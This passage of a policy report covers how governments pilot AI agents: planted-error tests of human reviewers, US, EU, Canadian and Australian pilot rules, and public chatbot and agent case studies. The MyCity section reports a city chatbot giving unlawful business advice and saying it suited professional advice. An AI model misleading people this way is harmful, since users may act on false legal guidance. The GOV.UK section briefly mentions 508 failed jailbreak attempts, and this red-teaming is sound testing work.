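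**Planted cases with known answers.** *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. The agency can still use planted cases to measure how many errors reviewers miss. It could add ten copies of old claims with deliberate errors to each day's sample of 200, which would take another 50 minutes to review. If reviewers caught 120 of the 200 errors planted over 20 days, their detection rate would be 60%. If they also found 12 real errors in the 4,000 sampled claims, the true number would probably be about 20.

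The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the agency will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The agency also has to keep the copies out of the live system, so that nobody receives a decision on a fake claim.

**Rotation and breaks.** The case for rotating reviewers depends on the work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that mammogram readers mostly improved as they worked, unlike radar operators. A likely reason is that they could look at each image for as long as they needed, whereas a radar signal disappears. Rotation is therefore more promising for an officer watching live alarms than for one reading files at their own pace. Neither result directly tests rotation. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that reviewers who give repeated approvals also need breaks.

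**Showing uncertainty.** Evidence on confidence scores is mixed. Gosciak and colleagues note that these scores may not improve accuracy when people and the model make similar mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes a more promising approach, in which the system offers a set of plausible answers instead of one. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from that set.

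General warnings may help people notice errors. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But Gosciak and colleagues caution that warnings can also reduce trust in correct suggestions. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, as they did in studies Green cites.

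A cheaper measure is to make reviewers answer for their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. A supervisor could discuss a few missed errors with each reviewer every month. The reviewers would also need enough time per case. Otherwise, as Green warns, the agency would be blaming them for its own staffing decisions.

### Testing the reviewers before production

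Reviewers who catch errors in a trial may miss them in production, where there are more cases and a smaller share contain errors. Suppose an officer in the agency's trial checks 20 claims a day and 5% are decided wrongly, so the officer encounters about one error a day. In production, the same officer checks 84 claims a day and 0.5% are decided wrongly. The officer then encounters an error about once every two and a half days, after roughly 200 correct decisions.

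Even one correct result may make people less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people checked a coding agent's work. Some tasks contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the agent visibly failed, they caught 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group is very small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But an agency should be wary of a trial in which the agent fails often, because those failures may keep reviewers unusually alert.

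Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether oversight works. In the same study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden defect. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between opinion and performance in Colorado, where staff who decide unemployment claims tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. They rated the tool highly, but in a randomised trial on past claims it didn't improve quality or efficiency compared with staff working without it.

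The agency should therefore test its reviewers at the volume and error rate it expects in production. If ten reviewers each check 84 claims a day for 20 days, they will check 16,800 claims. Planting errors in 0.5% of these gives 84 test cases, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 11 percentage points. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they would miss about 20 of the 50 wrong decisions each day even if they checked all 10,000 claims.

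The agency has to decide before the test whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, adding human approval to the procedure won't make the agent ready. The agency could instead let the agent approve claims but not refuse them, or keep it in parallel operation until it makes fewer mistakes. If the agent goes live, the agency should repeat the test every few months, because reviewers who did well at first may become less careful after a year in which the agent made almost no mistakes.

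## Which legal rules apply to pilots, and which only to full use?

An agency may have no legal duty to test its reviewers while its agent is still in a pilot. Several governments relax their rules for AI systems that aren't yet in full use, but they differ on when full use begins. In the United States, agencies largely decide this for themselves.

### What counts as high-impact in the United States

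The main rules for US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. An American version of the invented benefits agency would have to follow the memorandum. It doesn't bind cities, so the invented permit office could only borrow from it. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably couldn't sue the benefits agency just for ignoring it.

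AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on civil rights or privacy, access to services such as housing and credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. An agent that decides benefit claims qualifies. OMB also presumes that some uses, such as diagnosing patients, are high-impact. An official who decides that a particular one of these uses is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time.

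For high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment, including a review by somebody in the agency who didn't help develop the system
- monitor the system for harm and for changes after launch
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
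- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were doing all this. They must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

### Two ways around the minimum practices

Pilots are exempt from all seven practices if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and track the certification centrally. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

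These conditions are in section 4(a)(i) of the memorandum's appendix, although OMB's reporting guidance mistakenly cites section 4(a)(ii), which deals with waivers. A more serious problem is that the conditions are vague. OMB gives no figure for scale or duration, and the conditions about opting out and applying the practices both have exceptions. An agency that decides neither is feasible needs only a pilot that its chief AI officer considers limited. That officer is the only person who has to approve the exemption and is also responsible for promoting the agency's AI goals, which is an awkward combination.

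*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) lists the pilot exemption among the elements that M-25-21 added when it replaced the Biden administration's memorandum, M-24-10. The earlier memorandum required agencies to let people opt out of AI that affected their rights. M-25-21 dropped that requirement for systems in full use, so a claimant might be able to refuse an agent during its pilot but not after launch.

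The other exemption from the practices is a waiver, which can cover a system in full use. A chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system after finding, in a written risk assessment, that following them would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its reasons. A waiver therefore leaves a much clearer public record than a pilot does, which may be one reason agencies seldom use waivers.

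The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since given itself a broader power. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a directive in effect since September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still apply if DHS waives one of the seven practices. But those rules may offer no protection when DHS lifts a ban that exists only in its own directive.

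### Four statuses, but safeguards reported for only one

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | Must report safeguards if high-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | In development or acquisition | No |
| Pilot | Deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity | No |
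| Deployed | In authorised or active use for the agency's work | Yes |
| Retired | In last year's inventory but since discontinued | No |

An agency fills in nine inventory fields about testing, monitoring, appeals and other safeguards for a deployed high-impact system, but it can leave them all blank for a pilot, even though it is supposed to follow those practices where practicable. The inventory also has no field for a pilot's planned end date, the number of people it affects or the chief AI officer's certification. A reader can learn that a pilot exists and when it began, but can't tell whether it meets the conditions for the exemption.

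### What agencies did at the April deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded to the 3 April 2026 deadline. Among the agencies that did the required work, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the nine fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the requirements.

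Other agencies reduced the number of systems that had to comply. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Some of these changes were probably right, because the output of an office assistant tool is rarely a principal basis for a decision about a person's rights. But reclassifying a system takes much less work than setting up an appeals process, so an agency should have to explain why it reclassified one.

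Some agencies missed the deadline. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no independent review. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security had not posted updates. Homeland Security posted its update in July, three months late. In the meantime, the memorandum required it to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

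M-25-21 doesn't appear to have changed. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no replacement up to late June 2026, and the articles about federal hiring and the DHS directive still treated it as current policy in August and October.

### When a person signs off

An agency can also avoid the minimum practices by determining that its AI isn't a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, explains the reasoning that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision.

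This is a plausible reading of "principal basis", and the personnel office adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a system, which is consistent with M-25-21. But the office's reading depends on the human review being independent, and it may not be. In the food-benefits experiment in the previous section, a chatbot's wrong suggestions made caseworkers considerably less accurate. If a recruiter reads a summary and score for each of 300 applicants, these may determine which full applications the recruiter opens.

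Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Alder that such tools can strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the minimum practices. An agency that relies on the exemption should at least have to show that its officials catch planted errors. Otherwise, it would be using human review to avoid testing that could reveal whether the review works.

Homeland Security has reasoned similarly. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January the department listed 46 uses it had decided were not high-impact, although OMB presumes they are. For most of them, the department's reason was that they only supported decisions.

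These classifications are subject to limited outside checks. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by the April deadline. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general later called for better classifications of high-impact uses. An inspector general works inside the agency but independently of its programmes, so is a better judge of a borderline case than an official who wants to launch the system.

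### Testing on real people in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act binds public bodies, including cities, as well as companies. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mostly by their intended use. An agent that decides who gets public benefits is high-risk, but one that checks applications for home extensions probably isn't. Most of the rules below would therefore apply to the benefits agency but probably not to the invented city.

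The Act provides two routes for testing a high-risk system before launch. The first is a regulatory sandbox, which is a legal arrangement rather than an isolated test environment like those discussed so far. A developer tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority, and the tests can include real people. The authority gives guidance and can suspend the test. The developer remains liable for any damage, but doesn't face fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

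The second route is testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under Article 60. As adopted in 2024, the article has much more specific conditions than the American pilot exemption:

- **Approval.** The developer submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow silent approval.
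- **Time limit.** The test may last six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
- **Registration.** The test must be in an EU database. Entries about law enforcement, migration and border control are not public.
- **Consent.** People must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then not harm the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards.
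- **Reversibility.** It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Reversibility is the hardest condition to apply to an agent. The benefits agency can reverse a wrongful refusal by paying the claimant two weeks later, but it can't undo a rent payment the claimant missed in the meantime. It can't reverse an email to the claimant's employer at all. The article refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, wording that suits a system that produces a score better than one that acts in several steps. A cautious agency would apply the condition to every action and block those it can't undo.

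These tests matter less for now, because the European Union has postponed the duties that apply after launch. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation, 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moves the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

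| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, and marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The first entry comes from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, which adds that the delay doesn't cover developers of systems that interact directly with people, whose transparency duties already apply. The 2028 date comes from Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which describes the provisional deal. That date fits European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, which has the Act taking full effect in 2028. The sandbox deadline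 is less certain because FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* also describes the provisional deal, not the final text. The regulation also strengthens sandboxes and real-world testing, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so an agency should read the amended articles before planning a test.

Until December 2027, an agency can put a stand-alone high-risk system into full use without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, so it has little reason to seek a special arrangement for a pilot unless it wants the authority's advice. Data protection law and the Act's bans apply throughout.

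### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems in production and excludes those in test environments, so whether it applies to a pilot depends on what the system does. An agency can reasonably call a silent run a test, because nobody who decides a case sees the agent's output. In an advisory run, an officer who reads a recommendation before refusing a real claim is using the system to support a decision. The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so the safer reading is that it applies from the first day of an advisory run.

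On this reading, the Canadian rule needs no time limit, because a system can stay in a test environment for ten years without affecting anyone. Its disadvantage is that it has no intermediate category for small trials. A department that tries an agent on 50 volunteers has the same duties as one that launches it nationwide, including peer review at the higher levels. Some departments might therefore skip the small trial.

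Australia's federal guidance requires some controls, such as a kill switch, and recommends others, such as approvals that an agent can't bypass. A proof of concept can get the Digital Transformation Agency's "risk-based exemptions" from some controls, but an agency must confirm that its data suit the agent's autonomy before going beyond early experiments.

The New South Wales guide is only advice. The legal duties there come from laws, such as those on records and privacy, which still apply when an agency calls a project an experiment.

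### The rules compared

| | What triggers duties | What a pilot is spared | What always applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | AI is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects | All seven minimum practices, if it meets the conditions | Other laws; for most agencies, an inventory entry | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| European Union | The intended use is high-risk | Most duties that apply at launch | Data protection law, bans and liability | A national authority |
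| Canada | The system makes or supports a decision about a person | The whole directive, but only in a test environment | Other laws, such as privacy law | The department, with expert reviewers from level II |
| Australia | An agent moves beyond early experiments | Some controls, through undefined exemptions | The law, security and assurance rules | Mainly the agency |
| New South Wales | Other laws; the guide to agents only advises | Some of the owner's duties | Records and privacy law | Mainly the agency |

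All of these rules depend on the stage a project has reached, and the American, European and Canadian rules also depend on impact. Canada scores impact with a questionnaire, while the European Union relies mainly on a list of uses. Only Australia ties a duty directly to an agent's autonomy, through its rule about data. Autonomy matters indirectly elsewhere. At Canada's higher impact levels, a person must make the final decision, and in the United States, an official's independent review can take a system out of the high-impact category.

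It can help that the rules ignore autonomy, because an agency can't escape them by adding a person who approves everything. But an agency could also give its agent much more freedom during an American pilot without triggering any new duty, as long as the pilot stayed limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer might certify an agent that drafts letters and find six months later that it is sending them. The certification should therefore list what the agent may do and lapse if the agency adds a permission.

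### How a pilot can last for years

Nothing in M-25-21 stops an agency from calling a system a pilot after it has become part of daily work. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes two possible cases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had listed a tool that captures and analyses licence plates as deployed, with a start date of September 2025. In July 2026, it changed the status to "pilot" without explanation and deleted its entries on safeguards, which had only read "in progress". A Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water, with a start date of September 2024, was still listed as a pilot in January 2026.

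FedScoop takes these as the dates when the tools became operational, but they may be the dates when pilots began, because the inventory uses one field for both. The Coast Guard may therefore have run a genuine pilot for 16 months. ICE may also have cut its tool back to a small trial, which is what phased governance recommends for a system that isn't ready. The public can't tell whether it did, because the inventory doesn't include how many officers use the tool or how many plates it records.

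That uncertainty is the main problem with the exemption. Returning a system to an earlier stage should expose fewer people to its mistakes, but if the agency changes only the label, just as many people are exposed and the agency has fewer duties towards them.

### Would tighter limits close the loophole?

A time limit is the easiest limit to check. If the United States had a one-year maximum like the European one, the Coast Guard pilot would have had to end or meet the full requirements by September 2025. But a time limit alone doesn't cap the harm a pilot can do. Suppose the invented benefits agency runs its agent on all its claims, 10,000 a day, for six months of 20 working days each. The "pilot" would decide 1.2 million claims and, at the illustrative error rate of 0.5%, get 6,000 of them wrong.

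The agency therefore also needs a cap on the number of claims, which is harder to set. With 500 claims, it would expect two or three wrong decisions, but would have an 8% chance of seeing none and concluding that the agent was better than it is. With 3,000 claims, it would learn much more, but would expect about 15 wrong decisions. A sensible cap is the smallest number of claims that would let the agency answer the pilot's question. The agency has to work this out beforehand, because nearly any number of claims will seem useful to a team that wants to continue.

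The limits on a pilot's time and number of people fail if the agency can reset them by starting a new pilot. It could end a pilot on Friday and open "phase two" with a slightly different agent on Monday. To prevent this, the limits should apply to the total time and number of people across all versions of an agent that do the same job, unless somebody outside the project agrees that the new version needs a fresh trial.

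Consent protects people only if they can refuse without losing anything. A claimant who needs money this week may accept the agent because the queue for a person is longer, so the agency would have to offer both at the same speed. Volunteers may also be younger or better with computers than other claimants, so the agency would learn little about the rest from their results. Consent isn't practical for a camera that records every passing car. The American condition may not cover the drivers anyway, because it refers to people who "may interact with the AI". An officer who searches for a plate interacts with the system, but the car's owner probably doesn't.

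The European conditions come closest to closing the loophole because they combine a time limit with consent, reversibility and approval from outside the project. They still set no general limit on the number of people involved, and a national authority with too few staff might let plans through by not answering within 30 days. The United States could make a modest improvement by publishing each pilot's end date, maximum number of people and certification in the inventory. A pilot that passed its end date would automatically lose its exemption, and the agency would have to stop it or follow all seven practices. An inspector general could then find overdue pilots by sorting the inventory by end date.

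An agency that could no longer extend its pilot might still avoid the rules by deciding that the system was never high-impact. ICE's sister agency, Customs and Border Protection, downgraded an identity tool for travellers in the July inventory, gave no reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. Limits on pilots must therefore come with a rule that agencies publish their reasons for every downgrade. M-25-21 already requires a public summary, with reasons, whenever an agency decides that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact, so the solution is partly to enforce the existing rule.

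### Why exempt pilots at all?

It makes sense to treat pilots more lightly, because some of the minimum practices require knowledge that only a pilot can provide. For instance, an impact assessment has to compare the system's costs and benefits with those of the existing process, and these figures are mostly guesses before anyone has used the agent. Heavy requirements can also discourage useful trials. The personnel office wrote its hiring memo partly because it thought "overly cautious" agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

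Fruits and Sperry (2025), in *OSTP AI Comments 2025*, want US agencies to use waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals to permit AI and gather data about it. They are writing about barriers to AI in general rather than the government's own systems, but their argument also applies to those systems, because an agency can't learn which rules it needs without some real use.

Their example of success is a 2004 law on commercial space flight, which restricted new passenger safety rules while the industry was young and relied on passengers' informed consent. Congress originally meant the restriction to end in 2012, but has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. The example shows that a government can let an industry gain experience before regulating it in detail, but also that a temporary exemption can easily become a lasting one. Consent is harder to rely on for benefits than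 for space flight, which passengers choose, because few people choose to need benefits.

An exemption doesn't have to cover all seven practices, because some take much less work than others in a small pilot. For 50 claimants, an appeals process could be one officer with a phone number and the power to reverse a decision. A fail-safe and basic training are also easy to provide at that scale, and leaving them out may harm people outside the project. The agency could postpone the full cost analysis and the plan for long-term monitoring until it knows whether the agent is worth keeping. It would need to be stricter about testing, so that it finds basic failures, such as being unable to read a payslip, before volunteers use the agent.

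## What has happened when governments put AI systems into public use?

Lighter rules for pilots make sense if agencies use pilots to find faults before those faults reach many people. Only some governments have done this. Each of the five systems below dealt directly with the public or is meant to, though not all of them are agents.

| System | What it does | First public users | Latest known status |
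|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot, New York | Answers questions about city rules | Anyone, from autumn 2023 | Removed in February 2026 |
| GOV.UK Chat, UK | Answers questions from official guidance | 10,136 recruited users | In the GOV.UK app since spring 2026 |
| GOV.UK agent, UK | Guides job-seekers; may later complete forms | Not published | Awaiting evaluation |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Issues certificates and takes payments for fines | Logged-in users of the state portal | On the portal and in the app |
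| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated debts and demanded repayment | People who had received benefits | Abandoned in 2020 |

### MyCity: open to everyone and labelled a trial

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. The chatbot could only answer questions, not take actions, but anyone could use it.

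In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot with ordinary questions about running a business. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third nearly always is. A few days later, *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported more wrong answers, including that an employer may fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant may serve cheese a rat has bitten if it tells customers.

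The city's page had always included a warning about occasional errors. It did not prominently describe the chatbot as "a beta product" or tell people not to treat its answers as legal advice until after the first story. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but left the chatbot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible".

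Adams was partly right, because some faults appear only in real use, but testing before launch could have revealed these. If, for illustration, the chatbot got one in ten basic legal questions wrong, city lawyers who asked it 50 of them would have had a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

It is unclear what tests New York City did on its MyCity chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says that the office responsible for MyCity supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary was too brief for auditors to tell whether anybody had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The office may have tested the chatbot properly, but it couldn't show this from its records.

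The city later corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. Then, in March 2025, it extended the chatbot from business rules to all city services. Auditors who tested it that year asked the same question about business waste twice and got first a refusal, then a detailed answer. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful answer, but one about camps for a "5 year old kid" did. The comptroller points out that this sensitivity to wording could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

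The technology office and the comptroller disagreed about how often the chatbot was right. The office claimed over 95% accuracy, but it had excluded some questions. The comptroller counted every question and put weekly accuracy in August 2025 between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The comptroller emphasised that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the office preferred to calculate negative ratings as a share of all questions, which was only about 2%. Neither figure measures dissatisfaction well, because people who get a bad answer may be more likely to leave a rating, and those who leave none aren't necessarily satisfied.

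Officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February, with a notice that the "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed the removal in July.

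The "test" had lasted more than two years without a published end date or a limit on who could take part, so in practice it was production. Journalists found the wrong advice easily, so a limited live pilot with 200 business owners, in which staff read every answer, would very probably have exposed it while few people could act on it.

It is much less certain that the city would have stopped, because Adams knew about the unlawful advice and kept the service open. Better test results might only have given him the same information earlier. The more important missing control was someone outside the project with the power to take the chatbot offline. Neither The Markup nor the comptroller identifies a business that broke the law because of an answer, so the harm is unknown.

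### GOV.UK Chat: the same job, released in steps

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) built a chatbot for much the same purpose, but released it gradually. It followed the "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach, in which the government looks for promising uses of AI, tests them on a limited group and expands those that work.

The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the government's app. GDS had experts and automated tools score the answers, and watched people use the chatbot. It also recorded 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful responses, and all 508 failed.

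GDS also changed the chatbot as a result of the pilots. Some people in the first pilot got no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so GDS made the chatbot ask them what they meant. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%, which GDS attributes to its data scientists and to better underlying models.

GDS next released the chatbot in the public app on 26 March 2026, without advertising it. Over the following weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. According to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the chatbot performed as well as it had in the pilot, and the official launch followed on 14 May. AISI had helped with safety checks beforehand.

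If all 15,000 questions had received an answer, about 1,500 would have been answered inaccurately at the 90% accuracy rate, compared with about 3,600 at the original 76%. The difference is a rough estimate of what the government gained by waiting. In the meantime, most people had to do without a service that pilot users generally found helpful.

The evidence that the chatbot was helpful is weaker than it appears. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found it useful and 64% were satisfied. It also says it analysed 45 survey responses in the app pilot, and both percentages match that total (33 and 29 people). If they come from those 45 responses, the true share who found the chatbot useful could be from about 59% to 84%.

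A 90% accuracy rate is also within the range the comptroller calculated for MyCity, but the two figures aren't comparable. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and says many of the failures are incomplete answers. An incomplete answer about childcare is usually less dangerous than a confident one that tells an employer to break the law. An agency should therefore set separate limits for seriously harmful answers and overall accuracy.

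Journalists and auditors tested New York's MyCity chatbot to find faults, whereas nearly all the published evidence about Britain's GOV.UK Chat comes from the organisation that built it. GOV.UK Chat's staged release probably prevented many bad answers, but an independent test would make that conclusion much stronger.

### The UK's agent for public services

The same three-step approach covers a more ambitious project, an agent that deals with public services on a person's behalf. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, a press release from August 2025, set out the plan. The agent would start by giving advice on careers and employment. If that worked, later versions might change official records by updating the address on someone's driving licence, registering them with a doctor and putting them on the correct electoral roll.

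The government had already finished the "scan" phase, which consisted of user research and early prototypes. It planned to build and test a prototype over six to twelve months, evaluate the project before each new stage, and possibly offer the agent nationally from late 2027. Peter Kyle, the minister then in charge, promised to continue only if the technology proved safe and reliable, but the press release doesn't define either word.

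The partner is Anthropic, whose engineers work alongside GDS staff so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself. Anthropic says that people will control what the agent remembers about them and can opt out at any time. Using the agent will be optional, according to FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*.

The contract is unusual because its estimated value is £0. The tender notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), gives expected dates of October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. A free pilot is easier to stop because no official has to explain a large wasted payment. But a supplier that works for nothing presumably hopes for paid work later, and the government may find it hard to change suppliers once its staff have learned to build on one company's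 model. That is a good reason for someone other than GDS or Anthropic to judge the results.

Little is publicly known about the pilot. In March 2026, a member of parliament asked how it had affected user satisfaction, calls to government helplines and the accuracy of information. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied for the government that the pilot would be "concluding soon" and that an evaluation would follow, covering accuracy and value. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published that evaluation or announced whether the agent will advance.

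In December 2025, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) invited departments to join experiments with agents in three areas. AI Studio's *How might AI agents make work visible?* is one of a series of design notes by a GOV.UK team. The team has studied how people respond to agents and sorted government services into eight types to find out where agents would be most useful.

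In November 2026, the government announced another AI project for young job-seekers, this time in Liverpool. Engineers from a different government team will start work there in January 2027. Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) says that trained professionals will always make the decisions about a young person's support. The announcement doesn't mention the GOV.UK agent, and nothing published shows whether the Liverpool project is a more cautious successor to it or an unrelated project.

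On paper, the British plan has most of what MyCity lacked: a small start, an evaluation before each stage and a stated willingness to stop. But it still lacks published pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether the silence since March means the agent failed its evaluation, the evaluation is late, or officials have passed the agent but not yet announced it. The agent hasn't launched nationally, so it is too early to credit these controls with preventing harm.

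### Diia.AI: an agent that already completes transactions

Diia, Ukraine's state app and web portal for public services, has 24 million users, according to the government. In 2025, the government added an AI assistant, Diia.AI, to the portal. UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* reports that users had to log in and that the first service available in the chat was an income certificate, which people may need when they apply for benefits or a loan.

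The government then added more services and more users. On 14 May 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) that the agent had moved into the app, where it can also issue certificates of residence and take payments for traffic fines. The ministry describes an agent that offers services suited to a person's situation without being asked.

The order was sensible. An income certificate contains information the state already holds about the person who asks for it, and the state can replace a faulty one. A mistake in a payment costs more and takes longer to correct. It is unclear whether the government planned this as a series of gates or simply started with the service that was easiest to build. Either way, the invented permit city could copy the order by first letting its agent send people copies of permits they already have.

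The design may also limit mistakes. According to Digital State's *Diia.AI*, the Diia system generates the income certificate automatically and sends it to the user's account and email. This suggests that the language model only identifies the user's request, and that ordinary software fills in the figures from official records. If so, a misunderstood request might produce the wrong document or none, but not a certificate with an invented income.

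Fines need more care because an agent that notices a new fine and offers to take the payment makes it very easy to pay, even for someone with good grounds to contest it. The agent should make it just as easy to appeal, and should require the person to confirm the amount before it takes payment, in line with the Australian advice to keep a human in the loop for payments.

All the published results are about use. The Kyiv Independent's *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, which appears to be an official's own account, says that 100,000 people tried the agent in its first 24 hours. By March 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* put the totals at more than 200,000 users and over 6,000 certificates. That is about one certificate for every 33 users, so most people at that point were probably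 asking questions or trying it out. razomua.media's *Million in a Week* later reported over a million requests and almost 900,000 users, and said that former support staff now train the system and check its responses.

None of this shows how often Diia.AI makes mistakes. Ukraine's own contact point submitted the Diia.AI entry in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so the listing is not outside confirmation. No independent evaluation appears to exist. A useful one would take a random sample of requests and check whether each person got the right document, how many gave up, and whether anyone paid a fine by mistake. Until then, Diia.AI is good evidence that a national agent can handle transactions at scale, but there is little evidence on whether it does so safely.

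### Robodebt: a simple rule that did grave harm

If ordinary software does fill in Diia.AI's certificates, their accuracy depends on the software's rules being right. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a wrong rule. From 2016, the government automatically compared what people had reported earning while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. The tax records didn't show when during the year a person had earned the money, so the system often spread it evenly over every fortnight.

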